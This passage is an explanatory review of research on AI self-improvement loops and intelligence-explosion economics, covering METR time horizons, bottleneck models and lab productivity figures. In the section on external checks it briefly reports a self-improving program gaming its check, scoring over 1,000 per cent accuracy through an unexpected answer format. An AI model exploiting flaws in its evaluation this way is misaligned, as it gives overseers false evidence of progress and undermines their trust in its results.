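
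Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, review several self-improvement loops and conclude that most autonomous ones soon level off. In Self-Refine, for example, a model criticises its own answer and rewrites it, and the gains stop after a few rounds. The review also cites a finding that language models often can't correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and that their answers may get worse when they try. One possible reason is that a model may well miss the same mistake twice.

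Training each model on the previous model's output can make the models worse instead of better, which is called model collapse. Suppose 1 per cent of all texts concern some rare subject, and each new model learns from 100 texts written by the one before. The chance that none of the 100 mentions the subject is 37 per cent (0.99¹⁰⁰). In that case the new model never learns about the subject and can't pass it on. Real training sets are much larger, but they also contain many more rare subjects, and each generation can lose some of them.

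The loops that kept improving relied on a check outside the model. The rules of Go determined who had won, and the coding agents ran their programs against tests. Such a check lets a loop discard bad changes that a model judging its own work may keep. However, the loop then works only in domains where someone can supply a check, and it can exploit any flaw in that check. Zelikman and colleagues found that one of their programs scored over 1,000 per cent accuracy by returning its answers in an unexpected format.

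A reliable check wasn't enough by itself. In *Hyperagents*, the researchers removed one feature at a time:

| Version | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Improver can't change | 0 | 0.213 |
| No archive of earlier agents | 0 | 0.116 |

The archive helps because a change that lowers the score now may make a better change possible later. Without it, each new agent replaces the last, so one bad change can spoil everything that follows. The same problem ends most chains in the branching model, and an archive addresses it by letting the search restart from any earlier point. But results varied widely between runs, and some versions without an archive did much better than the typical score of 0.

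Even a loop that never stalls will appear to level off on a fixed benchmark, because no score can exceed 100 per cent. Zhang and colleagues suggest having the system generate new, harder tasks as it improves. That might remove the ceiling, but it would make progress harder to measure, since scores from different rounds would come from different tests.

### Time horizons in different domains

Training experiments can isolate cause and effect, but they use small models or short runs. METR's time horizons cover the leading models over several years. A model's time horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. METR's main estimates come mostly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks.

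METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) measured time horizons on nine benchmarks. In science questions, contest mathematics and programming, the leading models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, which doubled every two to six months. Their horizons for using a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. If horizons double every four months, a 50-fold gap means computer use was a little under two years behind the other domains.

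Tesla's self-driving system improved much more slowly, doubling about every 20 months. If one domain doubles every four months and another every 20, then after 20 months the first has improved 32-fold and the second twofold. The gap between domains can therefore keep widening even if every domain grows exponentially. METR found no domain in which growth was clearly slower than exponential.

Neither these trends nor the general factor in benchmark scores measures transfer, because developers trained each new model on many domains at once. The range of domains was also limited, and METR notes that the benchmarks largely leave out the skills of managers and nurses. It adds that benchmark tasks usually take little effort to score and are therefore easy to train on. Several horizons are based on estimated task lengths, and for video questions, video length predicted difficulty too poorly to give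 a meaningful horizon.

Later results are less uniform. *Think Fast* (2026) measured models that had to answer without writing out their reasoning, on tasks from a wider set of domains. Their time horizons doubled every 373 days, while METR estimated a doubling time of 182 days for agents with full use of tools and reasoning. The two trends were close until GPT-4 and then diverged. Part of the agents' recent growth may therefore come from longer reasoning and better tools, though the two sets of tasks also differ. Growth rates varied between domains, but the estimates for single domains were noisy.

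The software trend has become harder to follow as models improve. METR (2026) revised its tasks in January and got the same long-run doubling time as before, 196 days. By May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable because the suite had too few tasks that long. The statistical method also matters. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalysed 228 software tasks and found that an alternative statistical model was better than the baseline model at predicting which ones AI systems would complete.

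METR responded in November with longer, more open-ended tasks in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that required judgement than at coding. METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, but its staff did not consider any of them useful. Models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

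Both tasks lack an automatic check, so developers can't easily use reinforcement learning to train for them. The models' poor results suggest that years of rapid gains in mathematics and code have carried over only partly to judgement. Two tasks can't establish how large the gap is or whether it is closing. That would take repeated measurements on the same open-ended tasks, with people scoring the results.

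## When domains depend on one another

A self-improvement loop needs only the abilities that produce better AI. It can continue without better judgement, bedside manner or persuasion, so if gains transfer weakly between domains, the loop might continue while most of the economy benefits little. But AI research involves several kinds of work and depends on chips, electricity and money from outside the field, so progress in other domains can affect whether the loop stalls or continues.

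### Narrow gains without broad ones

In the model by Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms raise both narrow capability at AI research (C₁) and broad capability at work in general (C₂), but only C₁ feeds back into research. Algorithmic efficiency, A, then accelerates without outside help if:

ε(Ȧ, A) + ε(Ȧ, C₁) × ε(C₁, A) > 1

Here ε(X, Y) is the elasticity of X with respect to Y, and Ȧ is the rate at which A rises. The term ε(Ȧ, A) measures the effect of past discoveries on the pace of new ones, and the product measures the effect of the loop through narrow capability. C₂ doesn't appear, so algorithmic progress could accelerate for years while broad capability barely improved.

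Broad capability accelerates only if the sum stays above 1 with another term included:

ε(Ȧ, A) + ε(Ȧ, C₁) × ε(C₁, A) + d log ε(C₂, A) / d log A > 1

The added term, a "superelasticity", measures how the response of broad capability to better algorithms changes as the algorithms improve. If the response falls by 0.3 per cent whenever A rises by 1 per cent, the superelasticity is −0.3.

Suppose the narrow loop has a strength of 1.2. By the time A has risen 100-fold, its percentage growth rate is 2.5 times what it was at the start. With a superelasticity of −0.1, broad capability then grows about 1.6 times as fast as at the start. With −0.3, the growth rate of broad capability falls by 37 per cent, although the algorithms improve just as fast as in the other case.

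The response might fall because AI learns to beat people at optimising algorithms long before it beats them at other practical work, for which there is less data. Cunningham and colleagues find this plausible, since computers already outperform people at many well-defined optimisation tasks. They also concede that dividing AI's abilities into these two capabilities is too simple. A "narrow" acceleration would probably include much of mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check, and might spread to other work later.

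Their best guess is that the superelasticity of overall AI capability is near zero, because capability has risen quite steadily with the logarithm of training compute. But they measure capability with Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores, which leaves out most work that is hard to score. The index's steady trend is therefore weak evidence that broad capability will keep up.

### Growth spurts

The loop can also stall inside AI research, if AI is good at improving only part of the process. Suppose training a model takes two steps that each use one unit of computing power. The efficiency of a step is the inverse of its cost, and the costs add up:

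1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

AI improves only A₂, and A₁ stays at 1.

| Efficiency of the step AI improves (A₂) | Total cost | Overall efficiency (A) | Gain in A from a further 1 per cent gain in A₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.50% |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.67 | 0.33% |
| 10 | 1.1 | 0.91 | 0.09% |
| 100 | 1.01 | 0.99 | 0.01% |
| no limit | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A tenfold gain in A₂ raises A from 0.5 to 0.91, but no gain in A₂ can raise A above 1. The last column is an elasticity, equal to the improving step's current share of the total resources used. As that step needs fewer resources, its share shrinks, and so does the feedback to the rest of the loop.

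Progress can still accelerate for a while if the improving step starts out as the more expensive one. Suppose it costs 10 units and the other step costs 1. Its feedback on itself is 0.5, and the loop through overall efficiency and AI capability adds 1.2 times its share of the cost. Under the condition derived by Cunningham and colleagues, overall efficiency accelerates as long as the improving step accounts for more than about 68 per cent of the cost. Its share starts at 91 per cent and falls to that threshold when the step costs 2.1 units, at which point the whole process costs 3.1 units instead of 11. Measurements of the loop before then would correctly show self-sustaining acceleration, but it would not last.

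Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes "growth spurts". A spurt can also end because little room for improvement remains. If the programs that run calculations on a chip already use 50 per cent of its capacity, for example, AI can at most double their efficiency. The researchers expect the largest early gains where tests are cheap, such as in lowering the cost of running a finished model, and smaller ones in designing new architectures, where testing an idea requires an expensive training run. A stalled spurt can resume if AI becomes useful for the step that is limiting progress.

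### Domains that sustain one another

Links between domains can have the opposite effect when each helps the other. Davidson and colleagues model the economy as an innovation network, in which research in one sector makes research in other sectors more productive. The dominant eigenvalue of the matrix of elasticities between sectors measures the strength of the whole network, and growth accelerates when it is above 1.

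An example with two domains shows how this works, using illustrative numbers rather than estimates. Each domain has a feedback of 0.7 on itself, so a 1 per cent rise in its own level speeds up its discoveries by 0.7 per cent. On its own, each would grow more and more slowly in percentage terms. If a 1 per cent rise in either domain also speeds up discovery in the other by 0.2 per cent, then a 1 per cent rise in both speeds up discovery in each by 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.9 per cent. The eigenvalue is therefore 0.9, and growth still slows. With cross-links of 0.4 instead of 0.2, the eigenvalue is 1.1 and both domains accelerate, although neither could do so alone.

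The difference builds up slowly. If both domains start by growing 10 per cent a year, by the time each has improved tenfold, growth has fallen to 7.9 per cent with the weaker links and risen to 12.6 per cent with the stronger ones.

When the links are unequal, the eigenvalue is 0.7 plus the square root of their product:

| Effect of domain 1 on domain 2 | Effect of domain 2 on domain 1 | Eigenvalue |
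|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.98 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.7 |

The last row shows a cascade without a cycle. Domain 1 helps domain 2 a great deal, but domain 2 does not help domain 1, so the eigenvalue is no higher than if the two were unconnected. Domain 2 grows faster than it would alone, but its percentage growth rate still falls in the long run. Broad capability is in this position in the model with C₁ and C₂.

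Many weak links between domains can have the same effect as one strong link, and measuring domains one at a time would miss that effect. For example, ten domains with a feedback of only 0.5 each would accelerate together if every one received 0.06 from each of the other nine, since 0.5 + 9 × 0.06 = 1.04.

AI software and chips depend on each other, because better AI can help design chips and better chips speed up AI research. Most other domains contribute little to AI research directly, but they can still provide money for it. In the version by Cunningham and colleagues, more capable AI raises the output of an economy or the revenue of a company, which pays for more computing power and data. The strengths of three channels add up: the core loop through algorithms, spending on larger training runs and more data for them, and spending on computing power for research. If these strengths were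 0.5, 0.3 and 0.25, the total of 1.05 would be just enough for acceleration. A domain can therefore help sustain the loop even if AI learns nothing from it, as long as customers there pay for AI. These economic channels work more slowly than changes to software.

Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives rough odds that different loops could sustain acceleration on their own: about 50 per cent for software, 65 per cent for chip technology and 80 per cent for chip production. The chance that at least one could do so is therefore at least 80 per cent. These odds are judgements supported only by qualitative reasons.

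The two-domain example assumes that the links keep their strength. If the cross-links fell from 0.4 to below 0.3 as the domains advanced, acceleration would end, as it does in a growth spurt. In the model of Davidson and colleagues, bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough. Much of the disagreement is about whether automation would spread that fast.

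### Whether researchers can replace computing power

Computing power for experiments is the bottleneck that economists have tried hardest to measure. If AI supplied millions of excellent researchers but the number of chips stayed fixed, the researchers might design experiments more carefully and so need to run fewer. But they might still spend most of their time waiting for available chips.

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily a lab can replace one input with another. If researchers become 1 per cent more expensive relative to computing power, the lab raises its ratio of computing power to researchers by σ per cent. The table shows how much research a lab does as AI labour grows, when computing power is fixed and the two inputs start out equally important.

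| AI labour | Research if σ = 2 | Research if σ = 1 | Research if σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 4.3 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 30 | 10 | 1.98 |
| 10,000 | 2,550 | 100 | 2.00 |

The right-hand column has the same form as the growth spurt, since research can never more than double. Whitfill and Wu show in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* what this does to the Jones equation, in which λ measures the returns to more research at one time and β how fast ideas get harder to find. Even if AI systems can fully replace human researchers, explosive growth on fixed hardware requires:

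- λ > β if σ is above 1;
- (1 − γ) × λ > β if σ is exactly 1, where γ is the weight of computing power in research;
- β < 0 if σ is below 1, which means that ideas get easier to find.

With λ at 0.8 and β at 0.5, growth accelerates if σ is above 1. If σ is 1 and computing power has a weight of one half, growth slows, because λ times that weight is 0.4, which is less than β. If σ is below 1, growth accelerates only if ideas get easier to find, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible. If ideas did get easier to find, a constant staff of human researchers could already cause an explosion.

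The estimate of σ uses 27 yearly observations of wages, staff numbers and chip rental prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became far cheaper relative to staff, and the labs shifted towards it strongly enough to produce an estimate of 2.58. On this estimate, researchers and computing power replace each other easily.

Then they changed one assumption and supposed that researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest models. Those models have grown so much that each such experiment has become more expensive relative to staff, even though each calculation has become cheaper. Under this assumption, they estimated σ at −0.10. σ can't be negative in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. Better algorithms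 wouldn't relax this limit, because they make the largest training run and the experiments more efficient in the same proportion.

So the same 27 observations support opposite conclusions, and they aren't enough to show which is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third as large as training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This fixes the number of large experiments, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues, who call the findings inconclusive, cite a very different estimate for the same company and year, in which experiments took 90 per cent of research and development compute and final training runs only 10 per cent. They suggest giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, or at least asking managers how much more they would achieve with twice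 as much of either.

Past substitution might also be a poor guide to what AI systems could do as researchers. If they were better than people at predicting the results of a large experiment from a small one, the same chips would yield more useful experiments. Whether that is possible depends on the problem. In *Landscape Shrouded in Clouds*, Cunningham (2025) compares research to a search across a landscape. Testing is the only way to learn about the landscape if the height of every point is random, but if it has a hidden structure, a few tests reveal a lot about the rest, and a better thinker needs fewer of them. Computing power may therefore limit progress in some parts of AI research much more than in others.

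### Weak links

Charles Jones, whose equation many of these models use, applies the idea of bottlenecks to the whole economy in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). A desktop computer has about 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but its owner isn't 100 million times as productive, because someone still has to decide what to calculate. He argues that tasks machines can't do well are "weak links" that limit what the rest of the chain can produce. As Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) points out, Jones accepts that AI's own capabilities will keep growing very rapidly.

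Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, calculate what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changed. If those tasks account for a share s of the economy, output is multiplied by:

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Here σ is how easily one task can replace another. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3.

| Share of the economy with infinite productivity | Output if σ = 0.3 | Output if σ = 0.5 |
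|---|---|---|
| 2% (roughly the software industry) | 1.01 times | 1.02 times |
| One third (roughly all thinking work) | 1.19 times | 1.5 times |
| 95% | 3.6 times | 20 times |
| 99% | 7.2 times | 100 times |

Most of the gain comes with the last few per cent. Infinitely good software alone would add at most 2 per cent to output. But the result depends heavily on σ. If σ is 0.75, unlimited productivity in thinking work would more than triple output, and if σ is 1 or above, output would be infinite.

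History fits the idea that progress has to spread to new tasks. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, at least 87 per cent of the productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened, even if machines had improved as fast as they did. The estimate relies on asking ChatGPT which tasks had been automated and when, a measurement they call "heroic". With a σ of 0.1, the figure falls to 57 per cent.

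They then simulate the future in a model with its own self-improvement loop: automation raises output, output pays for research, and research makes further automation possible. If AI continues the historical pattern, the gains compound slowly. American growth rises only from about 2 per cent a year to 2.5 per cent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 per cent higher than they would be at constant growth. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, the gains compound much faster, with growth passing 6 per cent by 2030 and incomes becoming infinite around 2060.

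Long-run growth depends on whether machines can do the last remaining tasks. If they can never do 3 per cent of all tasks, growth eventually falls back towards 0.5 per cent a year, the rate at which people themselves improve, whereas growth explodes if machines can do everything. With the historical pattern, the two outcomes look the same for 75 years, so economists could hardly tell from the statistics which one was coming.

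Coey (2026) replies in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that the model spreads new ideas evenly over all tasks, whereas companies have strong reasons to direct research at whatever is holding them back. AI might also act as a growing supply of digital workers, which would directly ease the labour shortage. Coey admits that these changes are much easier to suggest than to model. Directed research would also help only with weak links that respond to research. A hospital can't easily speed up a night shift spent with a confused patient, which is one of the tasks Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep for decades.

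Coey's other objection, which matters more for the self-improvement loop, is that the model has a single stock of ideas and so can't represent AI research advancing faster than other research. The economy could grow slowly while narrow AI capabilities accelerate rapidly, because that acceleration needs only the tasks within AI research. Jones himself warns that weak links may hasten the dangers of AI even as they delay its benefits, because an AI that is superhuman only at software could still be used to break into the financial system.

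### Picking the low fruit

Inside AI research, agents and people may find different kinds of improvements. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an agent to a short robot in an orchard. It picks quickly and cheaply, but only up to a certain height, while people can reach the whole tree. If λ is now the share of the apples within the robot's reach, then:

apples left = λ × e^(−h − a) + (1 − λ) × e^(−h)

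Here h is the effort people put into picking, and a is the effort agents put in. Both pick the low apples, but only people pick the high ones.

Suppose $1 million of human work finds about a tenth of the improvements that remain, and agents work ten times as fast per dollar but can reach only 60 per cent of the possible improvements. After $2 million, agents alone would have left 48 per cent of the improvements unfound, and people alone 82 per cent. But agents never find the 40 per cent they cannot reach, so people alone would overtake them at about $9 million. A lab with both should spend its first $2.6 million on agents and the rest on people. Two agents would be worth less than twice as much as one, because they compete for the same improvements.

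Each new AI model would bring a jump in progress, after which the pace would return to what people can manage. This differs from the Jones equation, which includes how much technology has improved but not which improvements are left. Two labs with equally efficient algorithms could have very different prospects if one had already made every improvement its agents could find.

One jump can still lead to another, because some of the improvements make the next model better and extend its reach. If one more point of reach exposes two improvements, and each adds 0.6 points to the next model's reach, then one point leads to 1.2. With only 1.5 improvements per point, it leads to 0.9, and the gains shrink with each new model. Compounding therefore depends on how many improvements lie just above the agents' present reach. Cunningham and Shetty expect them to be sparse in the main training of models,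 where tests are slow and expensive, and denser in the prompts and tools around a finished model.

Their evidence comes from early 2026. In an experiment by Andrej Karpathy, an agent tried about 700 changes to a small training program over two days and found about 20 that helped, which together cut training time by around 11 per cent. In a public contest to train a similar model as fast as possible, participants reduced the time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes. Two contributions from AI systems saved about 1 per cent each, while Muon, a new training method invented by people, had saved 21 per cent and spread to much larger models. Cunningham and Shetty estimate that an agent's work on such a problem is worth between a week and a month of skilled human effort.

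Later AI models can find harder ideas. The faster algorithms for 3-SAT and matrix multiplication from the autumn of 2026 were deep results that specialists had missed for decades. But both were in mathematics, where a proof settles whether an idea is right, whereas there is no such quick test for an idea about training a large model. The apple-picking model also leaves out the way human discoveries could help the self-improvement loop. When people discover something like Muon, they create a new set of small adjustments for agents to find, which can replenish the supply of easy improvements.

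### Losses on the way round

Nathan Lambert combines several of these bottlenecks in *Lossy self-improvement*, published in Interconnects. He writes that for self-improvement to take off, the loop must be closed, each model must bring a larger improvement than the last, and the process must not lose efficiency as it runs. He expects friction to undermine all three conditions, so that progress looks more linear than exponential in retrospect.

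Part of the friction arises because agents are good at improving a single score, such as a model's average error in predicting text, but a better score doesn't always make a model more useful. According to Lambert, over 90 per cent of the difficulty in the later stages of training lies in gaining the last 1 to 3 per cent of performance without making the model worse in other domains. The best researchers make many ideas work together, which he considers a different skill from improving one number.

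Gains are also lost as the number of agents grows. A researcher can keep three or four agents busy, and some can manage 30 or 40, but Lambert doubts that many people could think of 300 useful tasks a day. He cites Amdahl's law, a version of Thorstad's bottleneck argument for parallel work. If 5 per cent of a project must be done in sequence, ten agents finish it 6.9 times as fast as one and a hundred agents 17 times as fast, but no number of agents can finish it more than 20 times as fast. Finally, people will still decide who gets the largest amounts of computing power, and companies are unlikely to let agents use billions of dollars' worth without supervision.

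AI systems might take over directing other agents, but Lambert expects them to run into the same problem soon. OpenAI's use of agents in August 2026 doesn't test this, because it amounted to roughly one agent per person running around the clock, far below the numbers at which he expects coordination to fail.

In Burtsev's model, however, gains can grow from round to round even if half of each one is lost, so Lambert's forecast of linear progress holds only if the losses grow as labs add agents and computing power. He expects them to, and Amdahl's law is a good reason to expect it for any fixed way of organising research. But the limit of 20 assumes that 5 per cent of the work has to happen in sequence. If better models cut that to 1 per cent, by making decisions faster or needing fewer rounds of tests, the limit would rise to 100.

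## How strong the loop in AI research is

Only the AI companies can observe the loop directly, so economists estimate its strength from public data on benchmarks, staff and computing power, and from what the companies report about themselves. Two such estimates appeared in the autumn of 2026. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that the loop has a little over half the strength it needs to sustain acceleration. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that recent trends would eventually put the loop very close to that threshold.

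### A threshold of 15 per cent

Cunningham and colleagues multiply three terms. Acceleration sustains itself if the product is above 1:

returns to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of algorithms on capability

They measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. One point is a small step. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, and Epoch AI puts GPT-4o 2.6 points above the original GPT-4, which came out 14 months earlier.

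The returns to research are the r of the Jones equation. Efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled every year, so the economists set r to 1. For the effect of algorithms on capability they use 6.5, which means that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points and a tenfold gain adds about 15. They have almost no direct evidence for the middle term, so they work out how large it would have to be:

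1 × x × 6.5 > 1, so x > 0.15

Each point therefore has to raise research productivity by about 15 per cent. The 4.5 points added by a doubling of efficiency would then roughly double research effort, which is just enough for the next doubling to arrive as quickly as the last.

Their baseline is Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive, and an influential one had found the opposite. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff have since estimated that Claude makes them about four times as productive. If that gain is spread evenly over the 16 points, each point adds about 9 per cent, compounded (1.09¹⁶ is about 4). A doubling of efficiency would then raise research effort by only about 48 per cent, and the product of the three terms would be 0.56.

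### The weakest assumption in each term

Here r is 1 because two growth rates happen to be equal, but estimates of how fast algorithms improve differ widely. The table uses the range of estimates that Cunningham and colleagues cite, and keeps growth in research effort at threefold a year and the gain per point at 9 per cent.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | r | Product of the three terms |
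|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (main training, small models) | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| 2.5-fold (main training, frontier models) | 0.83 | 0.47 |
| 3-fold (the value they use) | 1 | 0.56 |
| 3.5-fold (all stages of development) | 1.14 | 0.64 |
| 10-fold (all stages, more recent estimate) | 2.10 | 1.18 |

Under the highest estimate, the loop already sustains itself. But research effort has probably also grown faster lately, which would lower r. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power devoted to coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

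The 9 per cent is the least reliable number in the calculation. It is based on people's guesses about their own productivity, and it combines a survey about Claude Mythos Preview with the score of a different model, Claude Opus 4.8. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. That figure also covers only human work, while research needs computing power for experiments too. They cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models. If labour has that weight in research, a fourfold gain in labour raises research effort only about 1.6-fold. The gain per point then falls from 9 per cent to 3 per cent, and the product falls to 0.19.

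The average could also be too low for the most recent models, because it doesn't show when the gains came. If the first eight points brought no benefit and the last eight brought all of it, each recent point was worth 19 per cent, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to be rising.

They also estimate the middle term without surveys, by multiplying the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers by a factor for the value of a better model compared with more copies of the old one. Existing estimates put this factor between 0.15 and 0.3. Even at 0.3, running AI researchers would have to account for about half of all research spending before the loop could sustain itself. No company publishes that share, but it is no longer negligible. OpenAI reports that its median researcher used agents worth $2,400 a day at list prices in October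 2026, or about $600,000 over 250 working days.

The last term is based on the assumption that better algorithms add as much capability as an equal increase in computing power. Gundlach and colleagues found that past improvements were mostly useful at large scale, so the assumption may not hold when the stock of chips is fixed. If better algorithms added only half as many points, the threshold would rise to 31 per cent.

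The choice of scale matters less here than it did for Chalmers. Doubling every score on the index would halve the value of a point but double the number of points gained from better algorithms, so their product would stay the same. An index that tested different skills could still give a different answer.

### Separate conditions for capability and efficiency

In *Efficiency vs Capability*, Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI defines capability as the share of AI research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency as how much research a unit of computing power produces on those tasks. If only efficiency improved, a growing number of AI workers would wait for people to finish the tasks that AI can't do. Improving only capability would spread a fixed number of AI workers over more and more tasks.

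The efficiency estimate divides the growth rate of efficiency by that of research staff. In logarithmic terms these are 0.92 a year (2.5-fold growth) and 0.86 (2.4-fold), so the efficiency returns are 0.92/0.86 = 1.07. The 0.92 combines four estimates, and the result depends heavily on how much weight each one gets:

| What the estimate measures | Yearly gain | Efficiency returns from this estimate alone |
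|---|---|---|
| Computing power needed to run a model that reaches a fixed score on science questions | 3.2-fold | 1.36 |
| Computing power needed to train a language model to a fixed standard | 2.7-fold | 1.15 |
| The same for image recognition | 2.5-fold | 1.07 |
| Only those gains in language models that don't depend on scale | 1.1-fold | 0.10 |

The compute needed to run a model is the most relevant measure, because it determines how many AI researchers can run on the available chips. But the estimate of its yearly improvement is based on a small set of models over about a year and a half, and has a 90 per cent interval of 1.5-fold to 6.8-fold.

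Tadepalli can't observe the share of research that AI has automated, so he infers its growth from METR's time horizons. Since 2023, the length of task that AI can complete with a 50 per cent success rate has doubled every 131 days, a logarithmic growth rate of 1.93 a year. He attributes 46 per cent of that growth to better software and the rest to more computing power. He estimates from the lengths of 96 METR tasks that each doubling automates about 60 per cent of the work people still do. If people do half the work now, they would do 20 per cent after one doubling and 8 per cent after two.

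The capability returns also depend on how easily one research task can replace another, for which he uses an elasticity of 0.61:

(1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93) / ((1 − 0.61) × 0.86) ≈ 3.5

Here 1.31 describes how quickly long tasks become rare. Without rounding the inputs, the answer is 3.45.

Both estimates are therefore above 1, but the 95 per cent intervals are wide, at 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and 0.60 to 8.22 for capability. Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of plausible inputs. The efficiency condition held in 56 per cent of them, the capability condition in 85 per cent, and both in 49 per cent. He warns against reading the 49 per cent as the probability of an intelligence explosion. He is more confident that efficiency is the likelier bottleneck, because its returns were lower than those for capability in 80 per cent of the draws. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove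 45 per cent of the uncertainty about the outcome.

The capability estimate seems to meet the capability condition comfortably only if METR's tasks represent AI research as a whole. They come mostly from programming and related work, and choosing a research question takes more than the ability to complete longer programming tasks. If AI remains unable to do some research tasks however long its time horizon gets, the share of research done by humans will stop shrinking and the capability condition will eventually fail.

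### Why the estimates differ

An earlier estimate by Eth and Davidson (2025), in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, assumed that AI already did all the research, so doubling efficiency would double the research workforce. Under that assumption, the last two terms in the formula of Cunningham and colleagues multiply to 1, and only r matters. Eth and Davidson compared how fast software improved in several domains with the growth of research inputs, and put r between 1 and 4. *Efficiency vs Capability* lists later estimates of about 1.2 for computer vision (with a range of 0.4 to 3.6) and 1.9 for language models (1.1 to 3.2).

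Cunningham and colleagues also set r to 1, so their lower result comes from the other two terms. These multiply to 0.56 instead of 1 because AI still does only part of the research. The 0.56 applies to roughly early 2025 to mid-2026, while Eth and Davidson describe what would happen after full automation.

Tadepalli's model lies between the two. People always keep some tasks, but the share they keep shrinks towards zero. His conditions determine whether growth eventually accelerates. His result is compatible with that of Cunningham and colleagues, because the loop could be too weak today and still pass the threshold later.

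The definition of research effort also affects the result. Tadepalli counts only staff, while Cunningham and colleagues include the computing power used for experiments and estimate that effort grows threefold a year. With their figure, Tadepalli's efficiency returns would be 0.84 instead of 1.07, and the condition would fail. His model leaves out experimental computing power, which he acknowledges could be one of the biggest bottlenecks.

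Naam estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, whereas a product of 0.56 implies only 1.8 times. Experiments could explain a gap of this size, because if labour is a third of research effort, Cunningham and colleagues' formula gives 0.19, and the loop would have to be about five times stronger.

### Code written, time saved and progress made

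Data from inside the companies could replace some of these guesses, but most of it measures activity. *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*, in The Free Press Journal, is one account of such data.

Agent output for the typical research employee at OpenAI reportedly rose 124-fold between December 2025 and August 2026. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) adds that by October each researcher ran agents for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May.

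At Anthropic, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Some of the extra code does work that people would otherwise have left undone. In April, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. The fixes are useful, but they didn't save Anthropic four years of work, because nobody would have made them without Claude.

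The fourfold estimate comes closer to measuring time saved. In March, Anthropic asked 130 research staff how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview compared with working without AI, counting only projects they would have done anyway. The median answer was about four times as much, which the company considers plausible but somewhat high. Technical workers in a METR survey cited by Cunningham and colleagues reported gains of only 1.4-fold to twofold.

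OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40 per cent of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30 per cent of its computing power. If a team with agents and 60 per cent of its people does as well as the full team without agents, the agents let each person achieve about 1.7 times as much. This estimate rests on a hypothetical question, but it is far below the growth in agent use.

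Progress in AI research should show up in the models. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (iXBT, 2026), OpenAI's frontier models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's own estimate is 14 points a year since late 2024.

| Measure | Increase |
|---|---|
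| Agent output for a typical research employee at OpenAI, December 2025 to August 2026 | 124-fold |
| Agent working time per researcher at OpenAI, May to October 2026 | 11-fold |
| Code merged per engineer at Anthropic, 2024 to mid-2026 | 8-fold |
| Output with Claude compared with no AI, as Anthropic's research staff estimated it in March 2026 | 4-fold |
| OpenAI's yearly gain in capability points compared with Epoch AI's trend | 1.2-fold |

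The rows cover different periods and companies, so nobody can calculate how much is lost between one row and the next. Still, the gains get much smaller as the measures get closer to research progress. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind its activity figures because the work hardest to automate takes up a growing share of researchers' effort. Even the 1.2-fold difference may have come from extra computing power or the choice of models.

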